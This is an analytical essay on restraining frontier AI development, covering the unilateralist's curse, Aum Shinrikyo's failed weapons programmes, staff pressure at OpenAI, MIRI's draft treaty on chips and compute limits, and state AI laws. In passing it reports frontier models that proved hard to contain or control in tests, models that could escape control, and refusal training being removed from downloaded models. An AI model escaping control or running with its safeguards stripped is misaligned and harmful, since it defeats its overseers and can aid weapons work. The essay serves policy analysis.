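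In the first section's example, the prize was worth 10, the disaster −100 and the true risk was 20%, but going ahead looked worthwhile to anyone who put the risk below about 9%. Suppose each of five developers has a one-in-ten chance of making an estimate that low. The chance that at least one goes ahead is then 41%, even though all five dread the disaster. If the project needed approval from three of the five, the chance would be below 1%.

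Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage people from acting alone. An entry on the EA Forum suggests that a group could decide together, talk before anyone acts, or adopt a norm of deferring to other members. One of its examples of acting alone is the release of rabbits in Australia, which nobody has been able to undo.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replies that even the people who proposed the principle concede that history does not support it. Plenty of useful work has indeed begun with someone who ignored the consensus. But how many good projects conformity would block depends on the voting rule. If the true risk in the example were 2%, going ahead would be worth 7.8. If each of the five developers had a 90% chance of recognising this, a majority would approve the project 99% of the time, but it would go ahead only 59% of the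 time if every developer had a veto.

### The apocalyptic residual

Discussion can correct a mistaken estimate, but it may not help with someone who would do harm knowingly. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 article by Bostrom, uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for actors who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In his main example, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could confiscate glass and raid homes, but "nihilists, extortionists, revanchists" and people who were merely curious would still destroy many cities.

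The hypothesis is that technology will eventually make such devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have widely varying motives. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

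The argument is much stronger for cheap technologies than for expensive ones. If one person in a million belonged to the apocalyptic residual, it would have about 8,000 members, and a bomb that anyone could make would certainly be available to some of them. If the heads of five AI companies were a random sample of humanity, the chance that at least one of them belonged to it would be one in 200,000. They are not a random sample, but a technology that only five organisations can afford is still very different from the bomb in Bostrom's example.

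Ćirković proposes shrinking the residual through deradicalisation. The holdout formula suggests this would help most, proportionally, when there are few developers. Halving p, each developer's chance of holding out, from 2% to 1% cuts the chance of at least one holdout from about 10% to 5% with 5 developers, but only from 64% to about 40% with 50.

### Where independence fails

The formula treats each developer's decision as independent, but real developers influence one another, and those that share a government, investors or beliefs will tend to decide alike. If the 50 developers formed five blocs of ten, and each bloc always acted together, the chance of a holdout would fall from 64% to 10%. But if one bloc did go ahead, all ten of its members would be holdouts.

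Other departures from the formula make a holdout more likely. Developers face the decision again with each new model. If five developers each have a 2% chance of going ahead each year, the chance of at least one holdout within ten years is 64%, the same as for 50 developers deciding once. An agreement can also raise each developer's chance of going ahead by reducing the competition for the prize. People who see little danger in AI are probably more willing to start an AI company than people who see great danger in it, although fear of what others would build has motivated some founders.

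The formula also assumes that any developer who goes ahead can succeed. If only one in ten willing developers could, the figure for 50 developers would fall from 64% to about 10%.

### What Aum Shinrikyo could not do

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo subway attack, is one of the clearest examples of the apocalyptic residual. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) studied its weapons programmes in *Aum Shinrikyo*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. They interviewed former leaders of the cult, including some on death row, but the head of its biological weapons programme refused to talk to them.

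The cult began as a yoga school. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, first promised to prevent Armageddon and later decided to hasten it. In 1990 the cult spent about $7 million on a parliamentary election in which Asahara won 1,783 votes. According to Danzig and colleagues, the defeat convinced him that ordinary people were not worth saving, and he ordered his followers to obtain a biological weapon.

The cult Aum Shinrikyo was well equipped to pursue unconventional weapons. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* puts its membership in Japan at about 10,000 by 1995 and says the group was willing to spend millions of dollars on such weapons. The cult's leaders included a physicist, a chemist, a doctor and a former graduate researcher in virology.

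In 1990, members of Aum Shinrikyo drove trucks in and around Tokyo, spraying what they hoped was a deadly toxin at targets that included two US naval bases, Narita airport and the Imperial Palace. Nobody is known to have fallen ill. One follower had fallen into a production tank and nearly drowned, but showed no symptoms of poisoning. Further biological attacks in 1993 apparently harmed no one either.

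The chemical programme did kill people. In 1994 the cult released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, hoping to kill judges hearing a case against it. Fox News reports that the judges survived, but the wind shifted and eight people died in a nearby apartment building. The Tokyo attack the next year killed 13 and injured thousands. These were terrible crimes, but they fell far short of Asahara's aim of bringing down a whole society.

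Danzig and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to how the cult was organised. A small circle of leaders did most of the weapons work themselves, which kept it secret but cut them off from people with the skills they lacked. Asahara's authority brought in money and equipment quickly, but gave control to people who were poor judges of the science. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) adds that leaders often exaggerated their progress to please him.

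The police pursued the cult half-heartedly but still caused it a good deal of trouble. In the autumn of 1990 they arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, without knowing that the cult was building a weapons plant on the land. Bleek reports that the cult took the arrests to mean a raid was coming and dismantled its weapons facilities.

Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, took the failure as a sign that mass killing with biological weapons requires much more than money, motivation and dedicated staff. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, was less reassured because the cult kept trying after each failure. He compared the danger to Russian roulette, in which a group fires blank after blank until "one of the chambers turns out to be loaded." Asahara's doctor, Tomomasa Nakagawa, told the researchers that the cult would have mass-produced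 sarin within a few more years. Rosenau's conclusion fits what the cult achieved, but the cult may have needed only more time.

A frontier developer has few of Aum's handicaps, because it can buy chips legally and openly hire people with whatever skills it lacks. But under a ban, a company that carried on in secret would have to choose, as Aum did, between keeping the work hidden and bringing in the people who could do it well.

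However, incompetence protects people less from a reckless AI developer than it did from Aum. A group that fails to build a working weapon can't kill anyone with it, but a developer could cause a catastrophe by being good at making AI more capable and bad at controlling it.

### Whether AI supplies the missing skill

AI could make the choice between secrecy and skill much easier, because a small group that can consult an expert model has less need to recruit strangers. Bleek emphasises the cult's lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing the work. A model that corrected a beginner's mistakes could supply some of it. The group would still need money, materials and a leader willing to hear bad news. Developers train their public models to refuse to help with weapons, but someone who downloads a model can sometimes remove that training.

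Danzig already thought in 2011 that smaller equipment and advances in synthetic biology had made small groups more dangerous. Aum's record is therefore better evidence of what a small group could do in the 1990s than of what one could do with expert help from an AI model.

AI assistance may help even more with building AI, because most of that work happens on computers. A small team with a strong model could do research that once took hundreds of engineers. The team would still need a large number of chips, so it would depend on the people who make, sell and run them.

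### Helpers with something to lose

Trager and Zagorcheva argue that analysts give up on deterring terrorists too soon because they picture a suicide bomber moments before the attack. A large attack also requires financiers, people who handle logistics and sometimes a sponsoring state. Many of these helpers value their property, freedom or power more than the cause, so a government can deter them by threatening what they value, even if it cannot deter the bomber.

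They also recommend making threats apply early, when success is least certain. A helper gives up when the expected punishment outweighs the benefit of success multiplied by the probability of success. Suppose success would be worth 10 to an investor and the chance of getting caught is one in ten. While the project has a 10% chance of working, any penalty above 10 deters the investor. Once it has a 90% chance, the penalty must exceed 90.

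Helpers also have to be better off complying with a threat than defying it. Trager and Zagorcheva favoured accommodating some of the aims of the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a separatist group in the Philippines, and threatening to withdraw the concessions if it worked with al-Qaeda. A cloud company could likewise keep the rest of its business as long as it refused to host a forbidden training run.

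The table applies this reasoning to the helpers of a reckless AI company.

| Helper | What it could lose | How hard it is to replace | Main weakness as a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Pay, shares, and liberty if the work is illegal | Easy one at a time, very hard all at once | They usually gain if the company succeeds |
| Investors | Money and reputation | Easy while others want to invest | They may know little about the models |
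| Chip suppliers | Export licences and other customers | Very hard | They cannot take back chips already sold |
| Cloud providers | Licences and other customers | Hard, unless the company owns its data centres | Some own shares in the developer or build frontier models themselves |

Trager and Zagorcheva caution that deterring particular individuals weakens a group only if the group has trouble replacing them. A reckless leader who cannot replace suppliers can be held up by any one of them. If a project needs five such suppliers and each independently has a 20% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 67%. If the leader can replace them, a refusal may delay the project by only a few weeks.

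Helpers must also know what the work is for before they can refuse to do it. Bleek thinks that many ordinary members of Aum worked in its weapons facilities without knowing what they were for. The leaders did know, but found it hard to leave because they had taken part in crimes. In 1989, before the weapons programmes began, members strangled a follower who wanted to leave and knew about a death the cult had covered up. An AI company cannot hold its staff this way, but it can divide the work so that few people see all of it. A government running a secret project could also imprison anyone who talked.

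### The staff who brought Altman back

In November 2023 the staff of OpenAI overruled its board. The nonprofit that controlled the company had a duty to humanity rather than to investors, so its board could in principle restrain a reckless chief executive. On 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and main cloud provider, which had offered to hire them. By 22 November Altman had an agreement to return, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

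The threat worked because OpenAI could not have replaced nearly all of its staff, and because Microsoft's offer made leaving easy. If the employees had carried it out, much of the research would have continued at Microsoft. Employees also had money at stake, since many expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion.

This episode does not clearly show whether staff would restrain a reckless leader, because the board never pointed to a specific danger and a later review by the law firm WilmerHale found that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal. Some employees may have thought the board was the reckless party. But the staff used their power to support the leader against directors whose job was to restrain him, and they could do so again in a dispute that was about safety.

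Individual employees have had less influence. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024. Leike said publicly that the company had put new products ahead of safety. OpenAI disbanded the team and kept training more capable models.

### Doubts inside OpenAI and Anthropic

Three years after the board crisis, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They say many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models, which have proved hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders think researchers can solve this, while others want to stop training new models. Researchers and other employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety.

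Anonymous sources cannot show how common these doubts are among thousands of employees, and Mills does not report anyone refusing to work. Still, the account has some support. VandeHei and Allen (2026) note in *AI leaders beg* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei confirmed part of it, including a delay to the company's planned releases. Many employees of AI companies had also signed the July statement on pacing.

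It is unclear whether staff pressure contributed to the delay, because Amodei shares many of their fears and might have slowed down anyway. A harder test would be a chief executive who wanted to go ahead against the wishes of most staff, but neither the 2023 crisis nor the 2026 report includes such a case.

Staff might also persuade a company not to release a model and still leave the danger in place. Mills describes a debate over whether to reserve future frontier models for use inside the companies. Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A model that never reaches the public could still escape control or help to build a more dangerous successor.

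Employees who want to stop the work face a coordination problem of their own. One resignation changes little, but a third of the engineers leaving together might halt a project. They could promise to leave only if several hundred colleagues did too, much as Irving's conditional pause lets a company resume if its rivals carry on. In 2023 Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff made leaving less risky for them. Engineers who wanted nobody to build the next model could not count on a rival developer to hire them to help prevent it.

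Staff may become a weaker check on a company's leader as AI does more of the research, because a leader who needs fewer engineers loses less when they walk out. The AI systems might refuse to continue, but the leader would control how the company trained them. The company would still need chips and electricity, even with few staff.

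## The view that rules must work whatever developers want

A developer that has replaced most of its engineers with AI still depends on others for chips. Many proposals for binding unwilling developers start with hardware because controlling chips is the most likely way to stop them, whatever their leaders fear.

The nonprofit MIRI, which criticised MAIM for drawing its red line too late, has written a detailed plan of this kind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft articles under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt work towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. A developer who exceeds the agreement's limits without permission "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", so inspectors only have to establish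 what it ran on its chips and don't have to prove its motives.

### Why chips are a choke point

Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90% of the market for making their most advanced processors, and it needs lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Two or three firms dominate the market for the fast memory that the chips also require. China has begun to make some notable AI chips of its own, so these firms do not control the entire supply, but a holdout could not build a rival supply chain quickly or quietly. China's claim to Taiwan complicates TSMC's position. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without signing an agreement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

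Large groups of chips are also hard to hide. A data centre with 100,000 Nvidia H100s, the usual unit of comparison, is visible from its size and electricity demand. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect finding one to be quite difficult below 100.

### From the factory to the training run

If a company in a member state owned 5,000 H100s, its government would have to place them in a declared facility and send the coalition a register of their location, type and serial numbers within 120 days of the agreement taking effect. The government would update the register at least every 90 days. Moving any of the chips would require 14 days' notice and the coalition's approval, and a broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory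 to the data centre, and a factory they could not monitor would have to stop making them.

The rules for training depend on the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that a training run uses.

| Training run | Rule in MIRI's draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, inspectors' approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with exceptions for uses the coalition considers safe |
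| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

For a training run in the middle band, the company would hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The company could use only training methods on an approved list. The coalition's technical staff could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

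The ban starts at 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, which is a low threshold. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than that, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about three times as much. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They also want the threshold low enough to allow for future improvements in training methods.

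Anyone could still keep up to 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, without supervision. At a realistic speed, 16 H100s reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴, so the limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training. However, agencies can only detect far larger numbers of chips from outside, so to catch someone with 50, a government would have to rely on sales records, whistleblowers and interviews with technicians.

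The draft allows inference, the ordinary running of a finished model, so inspectors must also tell it apart from training. Chips exchange much more data during training than during inference, so slow cables between them can prevent training while still permitting inference. Inspectors could also measure power use, or rerun a job the company had declared and check that the results matched. If no method gave enough assurance, the chips would have to stay off.

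### Cheats, outsiders and leavers

A member that suspects a secret data centre can ask for a challenge inspection. If the coalition's Executive Council calls for one, the host country must open the site within 24 hours. It has to accept up to 20 such inspections a year. But the Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and can order an inspection only by consensus, so as written, either country could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which MIRI modelled this part, is stricter, because an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it.

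MIRI partly makes up for this by letting the American and Chinese intelligence services run their own checks and by giving them everything the coalition learns. Members would also offer asylum to people who reported violations, and nondisclosure agreements could not be used to prevent such reports. These measures might reveal a secret project, but they would not give inspectors access to it.

When the Council finds a violation, it can require closer monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence could take "Protective Actions", such as cyberattacks, seizing chips or bombing a data centre. That member would have to state publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and it could not use the attack to annex territory or change a government. The other members promise not to retaliate. The draft thus sets written rules for sabotage,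 which MAIM leaves to each state's judgement. Scher and colleagues want force to remain available so that the agreement also restrains people who wrongly expect a recklessly built superintelligence to be good for the world, which would include optimists and many successionists.

Countries outside the agreement normally could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them, and they would face the same Protective Actions. They could still rent supervised computing time in member states, although the coalition could withdraw that too. A country that joined could keep its chips if it allowed inspections, which gives even a government that is not worried about AI risk a reason to sign.

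A member that wanted to leave the treaty would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. These terms go further than those of earlier treaties, but a government determined to build superintelligence could refuse. MIRI acknowledges that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions.

### What domestic law already does

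Governments routinely bind people within their borders who do not share their aims. An American slaughterhouse cannot operate unless government inspectors are on site, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. Both rules work even if the owner does not care about food poisoning or radiation. A government can refuse a firm a licence to start, and can audit it afterwards to find out what it did. If the firm carries on regardless, the police can seize its equipment and arrest its managers.

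Governments restrict research in similar ways. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, US agencies can forbid inventors from publishing or even using their own inventions. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, is therefore more hopeful about domestic regulation than about international agreements, though he calls himself fairly pessimistic about both (*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, 2026). He favours making it illegal to proceed with dangerous AI development until a neutral third party has certified that it meets clear safety standards.

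No American state has gone that far. Three have passed laws aimed at frontier developers:

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
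| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

These duties don't include getting permission to train a model, so officials can't use them to stop a training run that looks dangerous. An auditor in Illinois may find that a company ignored its framework, but companies write their own frameworks. The fines are also small. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest of them. California's law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the level at which MIRI would ban training.

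The laws do give governments information they would need for stronger rules. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) recommends mandatory reporting and whistleblower protection for this reason, along with keeping track of chips while most are still in a few large data centres. Amodei's proposed federal law would go further than the three states' laws by making developers wait before using a new model to build its successor.

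### How long denial can last

Limits on compute become weaker as developers learn to reach the same capability with less compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains the usual way to measure these gains. If a new method reaches the same capability with a third of the training compute, the efficiency gain is threefold. A fixed cap then permits models that previously needed three times as much compute.

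Researchers disagree widely about how fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists three estimates in which it halves every six to eight months, a fall of roughly three- to fourfold a year. One of them, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), concerns running models rather than training them. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute and finds a much faster fall, with a weighted average of 60-fold a year and a median of 16-fold.

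The table below shows what would happen if these rates continued after the leading developers stopped. The first two columns of results give the time a holdout would need to catch up with the paused developers. The last column gives the time until somebody could train a dangerous model in a year on 16 unsupervised H100s, assuming for illustration that training such a model takes 10²⁷ FLOP today.

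| Yearly fall in compute needed | Holdout with 10% of the leader's compute | Holdout with 1% | One year on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.9 years |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 1.7 years | 2.7 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 1.1 years | 1.9 years |

Carlsmith uses a halving time of eight months, close to the one in the first row, and concludes that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing world-ending AI for at least a few years. He doubts that it could do so for decades, because a government can hide a small research team far more easily than a data centre. At the rate in the last row, even a few years looks optimistic.

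Progress would probably slow under a ban, though. All these rates come from a period when companies were spending heavily on experiments. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review which found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. If that remains true, limits on chips also slow the research that would undermine those limits. MIRI's 60-fold figure measures how many fewer resources later models need to match what others have already achieved. A hidden project trying to go beyond every existing model would have nobody to copy.

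MIRI would also restrict the research itself. It estimates that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to track where many of them work and to interview them. Monitoring researchers would help much less once AI systems could do the research. When MIRI wrote its draft, it judged that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much just by running. Amodei's account of AI speeding up its own development since the summer of 2026 suggests that this judgement is out of date. If so, an agreement signed now might have to police the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones.

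That is much harder. According to Barnett, a model that took 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train may run on only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Even if a developer deleted every copy of a dangerous model, it would have no reliable way to prove this to a rival government.

Public release makes the problem worse, because anyone can copy a model once its developer publishes the weights. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Several leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so the best models that anyone can download have probably trailed the frontier by only months. If that gap persists, governments would have only those months between a company building the first dangerous model and a comparable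 one appearing on the internet. An international ban has to begin before that release to stop such a model from becoming available to everyone.

Barnett sorts the ways governments could lose control by how easily they could recover. A state that refuses inspections may change its mind, and so may leaders who are unwilling to enforce a ban. But new training methods and the release of a dangerous model are almost impossible to undo. Governments might therefore agree on a ban only after it had become unenforceable.

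### Whether the assumption only moves up a level

A critic can say that these rules still depend on somebody fearing disaster. A licensing law can work even if the head of a company doesn't mind extinction, but only if a government is willing to enforce it. An international agreement requires several such governments, and other states must back down when threatened for sheltering a holdout. If the leaders of a great power accepted catastrophe, or wanted to build superintelligence themselves, inspectors there would have no one to enforce the rules.

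The objection is correct, but the assumption about governments is less demanding than the one about developers, because a government can want limits without fearing extinction. It may worry about mass unemployment, biological weapons or a company that grows more powerful than the state. Carlsmith points out that countries unconvinced by the danger of losing control of AI might still join an agreement to stop a rival from gaining military supremacy. Companies have fewer such motives for mutual restraint, since a company generally gains from being ahead.

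There are also far fewer governments than developers to bind. Suppose that 50 capable companies are split between two countries, and that each government has a 5% chance of failing to control its own companies. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one government fails is about 10%, compared with 64% in the earlier example of 50 developers who each decided for themselves. The percentages are invented, but binding governments does lower the risk if police can reliably stop a company once its government wants them to. Governments also have territory, trade and a wish to stay in power, and the nuclear record gives some reason to think that threats to these influence even leaders who talk like fanatics.

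However, a holdout government is much more dangerous than a holdout company. It can buy chips openly or build its own, imprison whistleblowers, and keep inspectors away from military sites. If it has nuclear weapons, a Protective Action against it could start a war. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most to MIRI's draft agreement, both have nuclear weapons. The agreement would probably work best against smaller states that rely on imported chips, and it would depend on American and Chinese leaders continuing to choose to stay in it.

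Nuclear non-proliferation shows how demanding this standard is. The treaty has 191 parties and probably limited the spread of the bomb, but India, Pakistan and Israel acquired it without signing, and North Korea did so after leaving. That is a fairly good record for a weapon whose owners can be deterred from using it. MIRI's agreement would have to do better, because a single superintelligence built without adequate control could cause the disaster. Scher and colleagues expect that even an agreement between the United States and China would last only a couple of years if nobody enforced it on the next closest country.

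Barnett argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI industry would also be worried enough to punish violations. This seems likely for the leaders who first sign an agreement. But an agreement meant to last for decades would go through many changes of leadership, and later leaders might not share the worry. Sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them, so a government could sincerely support the ban and still prefer that other countries enforce it.

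Neither government is close to accepting such an agreement. Scher and colleagues wrote that as of mid-2025 neither was concerned enough to halt AI development, and in October 2026 Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety. Governments have not passed a rule that would stop a training run, so a reckless developer in either country could ignore its rivals' fears today without breaking one. This could continue even if the countries' leaders care about the risk of extinction.

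### The power to enforce

The more completely a regime controls AI, the more anyone would gain by controlling the regime. In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, Thedavidsj objects that people often compare the danger of AI with a delay they assume is harmless, and forget that whoever ran a system for controlling the world's compute would hold great power. Governments could use the system's inspectors and informants against political opponents.

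Domestic regulators limit this danger by staying out of the business they regulate. Carlsmith notes that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any. No equally neutral body exists between countries. To judge whether an American model was safe, international staff would need to see how it worked, and the US government would assume that the details would soon reach China. One option is to share everything in a single project, which would put the most powerful technology in the world under one management. Another is to ban further development, which avoids the need to share secrets but also prevents anyone from developing safe AI while the ban lasts.

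Carlsmith thinks that being highly confident nobody was secretly improving algorithms anywhere would require surveillance that is "extremely scary in itself", more so than tracking chips. A government could therefore accept inspectors in data centres but refuse to let them monitor its scientists, which would protect people's freedom but make the ban stop working sooner.

Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse for freedom. If a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, they expect perhaps one to ten people to hold control, with minimal public oversight. Their draft leaves chips in private hands and bars the coalition's inspectors from taking data away. This is a good answer to someone who thinks that superintelligence is near and that its makers might keep control of it. It is less convincing to someone who expects slower progress, because they would face the surveillance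 immediately to prevent a private dictatorship that they consider a remote risk.

The draft also gives the United States and China a great deal of power. The Executive Council can amend the agreement without a vote of the other members, and it appoints the official who may approve exceptions to the training ban. As long as the council has only those two members, they could therefore agree to train a model that everyone else was forbidden to build. Other countries would have to accept that possibility when they gave up the right to their own unsupervised chips, and some might decline to join because of it.
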